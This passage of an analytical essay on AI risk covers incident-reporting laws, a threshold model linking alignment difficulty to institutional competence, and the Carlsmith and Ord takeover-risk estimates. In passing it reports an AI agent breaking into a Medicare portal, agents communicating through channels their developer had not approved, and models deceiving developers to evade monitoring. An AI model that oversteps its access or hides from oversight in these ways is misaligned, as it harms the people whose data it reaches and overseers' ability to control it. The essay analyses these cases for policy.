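In a simulation with strong enmity, the race was safer with public capabilities when *m* was below 6 and with private ones when it was above 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness is most useful early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy can be safer near the end.

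Historical races illustrate these results. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented the rush. In the case of Sputnik, also launched in 1957, information sped up the race. Everyone could see the small Soviet lead, and the United States accelerated its satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke its rivals into a race.

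The missile case only partly fits the theory. The model would predict that the United States slowed down after learning in 1961 that it was far ahead, but the country had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The paper's cases were also chosen to illustrate its argument, so they do not test it.

A more important limitation for AI incidents is that the paper takes information about capabilities as given, without examining whether a state would choose to reveal it, and does not cover information about failures. The two kinds of information overlap because a break-in shows what a model can do, but a developer can partly separate them. In its email, OpenAI told Services Australia how the agent had entered the portal and what it had read, without explaining how to train such an agent.

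Other models of technology races support sharing selectively. Stafford and colleagues found that some lagging states hold back until they catch up, which is a reason not to share methods that would help them catch up. But in *The IAEA Solution*, a leader can sometimes reduce the risk by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. Neither result is a reason to hide a safety failure from a regulator.

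### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
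2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

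In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says the reporting system is meant to track "severe or high-risk events". However, three of SB 53's four definitions of a reportable incident require actual harm. The Medicare breach caused no reported deaths, injuries or large losses, and nothing in the published account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI, so on a plain reading SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. The Hugging Face attack is a closer case because the agents communicated through channels that OpenAI had not approved.

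New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law. New York's deadline is much shorter, however. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred, so it could not wait for a complete picture the way OpenAI did in August.

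The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The list is broader than the American ones and has no 50-victim threshold. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A company could argue that this exclusion covers an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

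| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
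| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None in the act | Yes, under a general EU directive |

The American fines are too small to have much effect on whether a developer discloses. California's maximum fine would have covered at most two days of OpenAI's spending on reviewing its records. In the second case of the earlier table, the penalty for concealment would have to rise from 30 to more than 80 for the developer to prefer reporting. A legal duty can still influence a company that wants to avoid breaking the law or expects its employees to report a violation.

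Both states also make reporting less risky for developers by keeping the reports confidential. California's legislators reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But confidentiality also means that other developers and the public learn little. CalMatters (2025) notes that companies' trade secrets may be removed even from the versions that reach state lawmakers. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028, but these may come too late and be too general to help a rival avoid the same mistake.

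Whistleblowers can fill part of this gap. California protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the authorities, including a company's failure to report an incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that protection is much narrower for reporting a danger that breaks no law. It covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents, and the danger must meet the catastrophic threshold. It excludes contractors, who often test models for safety. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue.

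New York's final act omits the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The omission matters less than it seems because the state's general law already protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person. LawAI judges that law broader than California's. The EU directive covers contractors and relatives as well as employees, but it protects reports of legal breaches, not danger in general.

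An OpenAI employee in California who objected to the 29-day delay would therefore have been in an uncertain legal position. The breach fell far short of the catastrophic threshold, and SB 53 probably imposed no duty to report it, so the employee would have had to argue that the intrusion or the delay broke some other law. Australia is considering a reporting duty for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one. Such a duty could apply to a break-in like this one even if no one was hurt.

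## What changes in the threshold model when competence reacts

Visible failures can make institutions more careful, while racing and secrecy can make them less so. Both effects fit into the threshold model once competence depends on difficulty. With competence fixed at 0.4 and difficulty *d* spread evenly from 0 to 1, the probability of catastrophe was 60%. A simple reacting version changes only the competence, which becomes

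c(d) = 0.4 + 4a × d × (1 − d) − b × d.

The middle term represents caution. It follows the hump-shaped curve of visible failures, so people become most careful when alignment is moderately hard. The factor of 4 scales the curve so that *a* is the most that caution can raise competence. The last term represents racing and secrecy. It grows with difficulty because harder alignment makes safety more expensive for a developer and gives its staff more failures to hide. The constant *b* is the competence lost when difficulty reaches 1.

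### Caution against racing and secrecy

Suppose that caution is strong and racing weak, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.2. Institutions cope as long as their competence is at least *d*, so the threshold lies where

0.4 + 1.2d − 1.2d² − 0.2d = d.

The terms in *d* cancel, which leaves 1.2d² = 0.4, so d = 0.577. Catastrophe follows when *d* is above that threshold, which happens in 42% of cases. If caution is weak and racing is strong, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.351 and catastrophe follows in 65% of cases. The table gives the probability of catastrophe for these and other combinations.

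| Caution | b = 0 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 60% | 67% | 71% |
| a = 0.1 | 50% | 59% | 65% |
| a = 0.2 | 41% | 50% | 57% |
| a = 0.3 | 33% | 42% | 50% |

The reaction lowers the risk only if it raises competence at a difficulty of 0.4, the hardest problem that institutions could handle without reacting. At that difficulty, caution adds 0.96*a* to competence, while racing and secrecy subtract 0.4*b*, so *b* must be less than 2.4 times *a*.

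At a difficulty of 0.9, institutions fail in all of these cases. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, their competence is only 0.33, lower than the 0.4 in the fixed version, but they would have failed at 0.4 too. Even without racing, *a* would have to be about 1.4 for institutions to cope at 0.9, and that would push competence far above 1 at moderate difficulty. In this model, caution lets institutions cope with moderately difficult problems they would otherwise fail to solve, but it doesn't change the outcome for the hardest ones.

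The reaction also changes how much improving institutions in advance reduces risk. In the fixed version, raising competence from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the same increase in starting competence lowers it by about 7 points, because the threshold moves further into the range where failures are becoming harder to see and caution is declining.

### When a harder problem is safer

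This formula always gives a single threshold, and every problem above it ends in catastrophe. But if people react abruptly, the risk need not rise steadily with difficulty. For example, competence might be 0.3 until failures become obvious at a difficulty of 0.4, and 0.7 after that. In a second version, failures become hidden again above 0.6, and competence falls back to 0.3.

| Difficulty | Failures stay visible above 0.6 | Failures are hidden above 0.6 |
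|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Safe | Safe |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Safe | Safe |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Safe | Catastrophe |
| 0.7 to 1 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Total probability of catastrophe | 40% | 50% |

A problem of difficulty 0.35 ends in catastrophe in both versions, while a problem of difficulty 0.5 does not. The easier problem is too hard for complacent institutions but produces too few failures to end their complacency. Partial progress in alignment research could therefore be dangerous. Lowering the difficulty from 0.5 to 0.25 would be safe, but if new techniques lowered it only to 0.35, the obvious failures would stop, people would relax, and the remaining problem would still be too hard for them.

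The philosopher Toby Ord raised a similar possibility in the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He suggested that the more obvious the danger from AI is, the smaller the risk may be, since nobody would want to finish building a system that was certain to cause a disaster. But he gave two reasons to doubt this. Nuclear weapons were plainly dangerous, yet some decision-makers saw the prospect of mutual destruction as an advantage. The evidence about AI may also stay uncertain enough for people to disagree, in which case those with the lowest estimates of the danger will go ahead.

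A warning can make the average developer much more careful but have far less effect on the least careful one. Suppose ten developers could build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of thinking the risk is small enough to accept. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. If a warning halves each developer's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls only to 40%.

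Quiet periods can also weaken institutions. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says he held the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control in very high regard before COVID-19, but that they did not live up to it. He has heard the hypothesis that both could have managed such a crisis a generation earlier, but lost the skill over decades of not needing it. If that is right, an absence of failures helps produce the low competence assumed here for difficulties below 0.4.

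Aschenbrenner (2021) extended this idea in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, his review of Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked. He argued that if an AI system had fundamentally bad objectives, people would try very hard to stop it and would probably succeed. The systems that did take over would therefore mostly be subtly misaligned ones that nobody minded much. His example is a system that maximises economic output and neglects opera.

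His evidence is that societies are often too cautious about new technology. In 2021, during the pandemic, American regulators suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects. In 2020, no country ran trials that deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to the virus, although he thinks such trials could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more and given a country that ran them a large advantage over others.

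Carlsmith accepted that such caution is some comfort, but named gain-of-function research as a counterexample. He also expects that in most cases where AI systems take power, people badly want to stop them but can't, rather than being indifferent. A slightly wrong goal may have terrible results when a very capable system pursues it to the extreme, because economic output might then no longer track human welfare.

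Aschenbrenner's scale is partly different from *d*. He ranks AI systems by how bad their objectives are, while *d* measures how hard it is to give a system the right ones. A very hard alignment problem could produce systems that have terrible objectives but behave perfectly. Risk can peak among problems that look mild only if such problems can cause a catastrophe, which Aschenbrenner doubts. His argument is strongest for bad objectives that are visible and weakest for those that stay hidden until people can no longer respond.

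### What someone would have to measure

These numbers are all illustrative, because nobody has measured *a* or *b*. Researchers would need evidence on four things to replace the invented curves with real ones.

1. Visibility. Researchers could plant known flaws in models, ask separate teams to find them, and record how the share found changes as the flaws become subtler. This would show whether visible failures really decline when the problem gets harder.
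2. Caution. Companies keep records of how many test runs they stop, how many they monitor and how long they test before a release. Comparing these before and after an incident, at several companies, would give a rough value for *a*. The comparison also needs an estimate of what would have happened without the incident.
3. Racing and secrecy. The relevant figures are how much testing companies drop when a rival is close to a release, and what share of the incidents they discover they report. Outsiders cannot count hidden incidents, so only auditors with access to internal records could supply the second figure.
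4. Required competence. Experiments can show which safeguards contain a model with a known flaw. They cannot show what would contain a system far more capable than any that exists, and the position of the threshold depends on that.

The second and third are the most practical to start with because the records already exist. They would at least show whether *b* is above or below 2.4 times *a*, if someone could express both on one scale.

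### Whether the response arrives in time

Caution lowers the risk only if it takes effect before the harm becomes irreversible, so the response lag must be shorter than the time between the warning and that point.

Carlsmith suspects that this time could be short. Aschenbrenner had imagined a frightening failure that people survive, followed by a moratorium during which weaker AI systems help to solve alignment. Carlsmith replied that the system at fault would need to be capable enough to frighten governments into restraining a profitable industry worldwide, yet not capable enough to succeed in taking power. He thought the band of capability between those two points might be narrow. How long it lasts also depends on speed:

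time available = width of the band / speed of progress.

If progress doubles in speed, the time available halves, even though the warning is just as clear.

The seven months, or 30 weeks, between OpenAI's first "High" and first "Critical" cyber ratings in 2026 give a rough idea of the current speed of progress. If a warning comes at one level and irreversible harm becomes possible one level later, institutions have about 30 weeks to respond. (The interval is used only to measure speed, since the "Critical" rating does not itself mark the point where such harm becomes possible.) A company can pause within two weeks. The auditors promised under the White House accord would be in place after 23 weeks, which is also soon enough. A law on New York's timetable takes at least 78 weeks, which is far too long. If progress were twice as fast, the window would shrink to 15 weeks and the auditors would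 also be too late.

Nobody knows the length of the window in advance, so it makes more sense to treat it as random. Let *T* be its average length and *L* the response lag. If irreversible harm is equally likely to arrive in any week that it has not yet arrived, the chance that a response comes in time is

exp(−L / T).

The table applies this to the case with strong caution and weak racing. It assumes that racing and secrecy take effect at once, since a company can speed up or keep secrets without legislation. The probability of catastrophe is 42% if caution takes effect in time and 67% if it doesn't, because then only racing has an effect.

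| Response lag | In time, T = 30 weeks | In time, T = 15 weeks | Catastrophe, T = 30 weeks | Catastrophe, T = 15 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (a company's pause) | 94% | 88% | 44% | 45% |
| 10 weeks (the same pause after eight weeks of missed signs) | 72% | 51% | 49% | 54% |
| 23 weeks (outside auditors) | 46% | 22% | 55% | 61% |
| 78 weeks (a new law) | 7% | 0.6% | 65% | 67% |

In the third row, faster progress turns a helpful reaction into a harmful one. With a 30-week window, the probability is 55%, below the 60% of the fixed version. With a 15-week window, it is 61%. The people and institutions are the same in both cases, but in the shorter window only the racing has time to take effect.

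The table overstates the value of short pauses because it counts every timely response as equally effective. Two weeks without training give engineers time to repair a known flaw but do not replace a rule that binds every company. A pause can still help a slower measure by lengthening the window, but a law with a lag of 78 weeks would need an average window of about 112 weeks to have an even chance of arriving in time.

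Carlsmith adds that rapid progress disrupts society in general, which makes a competent response harder, and that it turns a short lead into a large one. A three-month lead makes a company's systems 19% more capable than its rivals' if capabilities double every year, but twice as capable if they double every three months. Progress could speed up this much if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI.

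A response can also come too late for political reasons. Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite people, but during COVID-19 it did so only at first, and opinion then split along existing national and political lines. He concludes that a common threat brings a few months of unity, and that people have to act within that time. A measure that takes 18 months would need support for several times that long. He also found that the usual cycle of panic followed by neglect did not occur, because spending on future pandemics was weak from the start.

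### How the link changes a probability estimate

People who estimate AI risk often multiply the chance that alignment is hard by the chance that institutions are incompetent. Suppose each chance is 50%. If the two are independent, both are true in 25% of worlds. If difficulty makes institutions more careful, so that they are incompetent in only 30% of the worlds where alignment is hard, the figure is 15%. If difficulty leads to racing and secrecy, so that they are incompetent in 80% of those worlds, it is 40%. Two people can therefore agree about how likely each problem is and still disagree widely about how likely both are. With each chance at 50%, the chance of both can be anywhere from 0 to 50%, depending on how the two are related.

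The effect on total risk is smaller, because catastrophe is possible in other worlds too. Suppose its probability is 90% when alignment is hard and competence is low, 30% when only one of these is true, and 0% when neither is.

| Low competence in hard worlds | Low competence in easy worlds | Hard and low together | Total probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 15% | 34.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
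| 80% | 20% | 40% | 42% |

The joint probability nearly triples from the first row to the last, but the total risk rises by only 7.5 percentage points. Overall competence is the same in each row, so if institutions are better in some hard worlds, they must be worse in some easy ones. If the risk from both problems together equaled the sum of the risks from each alone, the link would not affect the total. It does here because the combined risk is 90% and the sum is 60%. Counting only the worlds with both problems exaggerates the importance of the link.

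The link matters far more when both events are rare. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he has trouble making "double catastrophes" a large part of the total risk. He was discussing extreme climate change combined with a second disaster, but the same arithmetic applies to other pairs. Two disasters with a chance of 1 in 100 each will coincide in 1 case in 10,000 if they are independent. If the first causes the second in half of cases, the chance of both rises to 1 in 200, 50 times as high. So if very hard alignment and very poor institutions are both unlikely, wrongly assuming that they are independent could badly distort the estimated chance of both.

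Difficulty and competence can also be correlated when neither influences the other. Rapid AI progress, for example, leaves less time for alignment research and for governments to prepare. The source of the correlation matters for reducing the risk, though not for estimating it, because making institutions respond better to warnings would do nothing about a correlation caused by rapid progress.

*The Precipice Revisited* makes a related distinction about climate change, between reducing a risk and learning that it was smaller than people feared. Countries reduced the risk by cutting their emissions below what business as usual would have produced. Scientists also narrowed the range of likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. A fall in estimates of AI risk could likewise mean that institutions have improved or that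 alignment has turned out to be easier. When competence reacts, the two are connected, because if alignment turns out to be easier than people feared and they relax as a result, the risk falls by less than the good news suggests.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith estimated AI risk by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true. All six concern the period before 2070.

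| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
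| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith accounts for society's response within premises 3, 4 and 5 rather than in a separate premise. In premise 3, he expects regulation, liability and public backlash to make doubtful systems less attractive. He also expects a good number of warning shots, and premise 4 can be true only if people fail to respond to them adequately. In premise 5, he allows that the world may still respond effectively after the trillion-dollar damage.

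This method can handle competence that reacts, since each probability can take the earlier assumptions into account. But people struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and Carlsmith warns that they may therefore treat the premises as less correlated than they are. To see how large the error could be, suppose society is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and the three premises have the following chances in each case.

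| Premise | Competent society | Incompetent society | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 5 | 15% | 65% | 40% |

The averages match Carlsmith's figures. But if premises 3 and 4 have both come true, the chance that society is incompetent rises from 50% to 87%, because that outcome is much more likely in an incompetent society. The probability of premise 5 should then be 59% instead of 40%. With the same correction for premise 4, the final estimate rises from 5% to 9%. Carlsmith may have already made this correction when he chose his numbers, so it does not follow that he should have said 9%.

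The example leaves out how a disaster might change society. A trillion dollars of damage is evidence that institutions were incompetent, which raises the probability of premise 5, but it could also shock them into competence, which would lower it. Yudkowsky's law of continued failure amounts to the claim that the first effect is stronger. Carlsmith gives some weight to the second. He thinks sufficiently frightening failures could lead to measures that would otherwise be out of the question, such as worldwide bans on certain automated systems.

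The opposite mistake is to count one response several times. Suppose that without any response, someone would give premises 3, 4 and 5 a probability of 80% each, or 51% together. They then estimate a 50% chance of a major reform that would prevent the catastrophe. The correct result is half of 51%, or about 26%. If they instead halve the probability of each premise because of the reform, they count it three times and get 0.4³, or about 6%, which is a quarter of the correct result.

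To avoid this, an estimator should count at each premise only the responses that could still happen. By premise 5, the warning shots have already failed to prevent a disaster, so only an emergency response to the disaster should count. Carlsmith's reasoning mostly follows this rule, because the responses he describes at premises 4 and 5 come at different times. The overlap is greatest between premises 3 and 4. He mentions regulation as a reason to doubt each of them, but a system that is attractive to use under premise 3 must already be attractive despite regulation.

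Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. Having fewer premises leaves fewer places to count a response twice. But he did not regard the agreement as much of a check, because he was trying to keep the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of six premises. When he entered low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

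### Ord's estimate and the response it already contains

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. He told 80,000 Hours that he reached this figure by multiplying a roughly 50% chance that people will develop something more intelligent than humanity in that time by a 20% chance that humanity will then lose control of its future. The 50% agrees with surveys of AI experts. The 20% is his own judgement, based partly on how difficult alignment researchers find their work.

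Ord's figure includes society's response, though neither of the two factors represents it explicitly. He writes in the book that his estimates allow for people taking the risks more seriously as the risks grow, and that they would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual. For all existential risks together, he compares humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets, and expects people to remove one before the trigger is pulled. With six chambers, removing one bullet lowers the risk from about 33% to about 17%.

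He does not give a separate figure for AI under business as usual. If the same ratio applied, it would be 20%, and the expected response would bring it down to 10%. A reader who halves the 10% to 5%, sure that people will react to warning shots, has counted that reaction twice. Someone who wants to know the risk if governments did nothing should not use the 10% either, because it assumes that they will do something. The estimate could also turn out too low if people find 10% reassuring and make less effort than it assumes.

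The response to the pandemic was weaker than Ord had expected. This is a weak reason to raise risk estimates that depend on a strong response, because preparing for pandemics differs from restraining AI companies and because, as Ord also points out, vaccines arrived sooner than experts had expected.

It is also unclear which failures Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five candidates, from an AI system that plans to seize power to one that faithfully serves a malicious owner. Ord mostly discusses the first but mentions others. The distinction also matters for how institutions respond, since they might become very good at catching disobedient AI systems and still be unable to stop obedient ones that serve malicious owners.

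### The case for keeping competence fixed

The fixed model has one number for competence, and people can argue about whether it is too high or too low. The reacting version adds two more, *a* and *b*, and the combinations in the first table produce risks from 33% to 71%. Someone with a conclusion already in mind could choose *a* and *b* to support it, and abrupt reactions and random windows would give them more to choose from. When nobody can measure the additional numbers, the more realistic model may give a less reliable answer.

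The evidence on how institutions react is thin. Three Mile Island and COVID-19 suggest very different reactions to a visible disaster, and the best record of an AI company becoming more careful covers a few months at one company. Carlsmith writes that societies grappling with widespread alignment failures are difficult to analyse in any detail because they involve so many actors and feedback loops. The uncertainty in existing risk estimates may also be larger than any correction for how institutions react. Ord says that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so the AI risk could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. He also told 80,000 Hours that people should do much the same whether the risk is 2% or 10%.

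If a law takes 18 months and the window is seven months, institutions will have to rely almost entirely on the laws already in force when a warning comes. Competence is then fixed for practical purposes, so the useful question is how to raise it before the warning. Opposing reactions may also cancel out. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, for example, the risk is 59%, almost the same as with no reaction.

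These are good reasons to start with the fixed model, and to use it when only the rough size of the risk matters. But holding competence fixed is itself an assumption about the reaction. The fixed model gives the right total only if *b* is about 2.4 times *a*, and the limited evidence supports that ratio no better than any other. The argument that institutions are slow applies to legislatures but not to companies, which can pause work, speed it up or conceal a failure within days, so a seven-month window gives them enough time to react in either direction.

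The fixed model is least suitable for judging policies that work by changing the reaction. Suppose caution is weak (a = 0.1), racing and secrecy are strong (b = 0.4), and a new disclosure rule halves *b* to 0.2. The risk falls from 65% to 59%. An analyst who holds competence at 0.4 would calculate a risk of 60% with or without the rule and conclude that the rule was useless.
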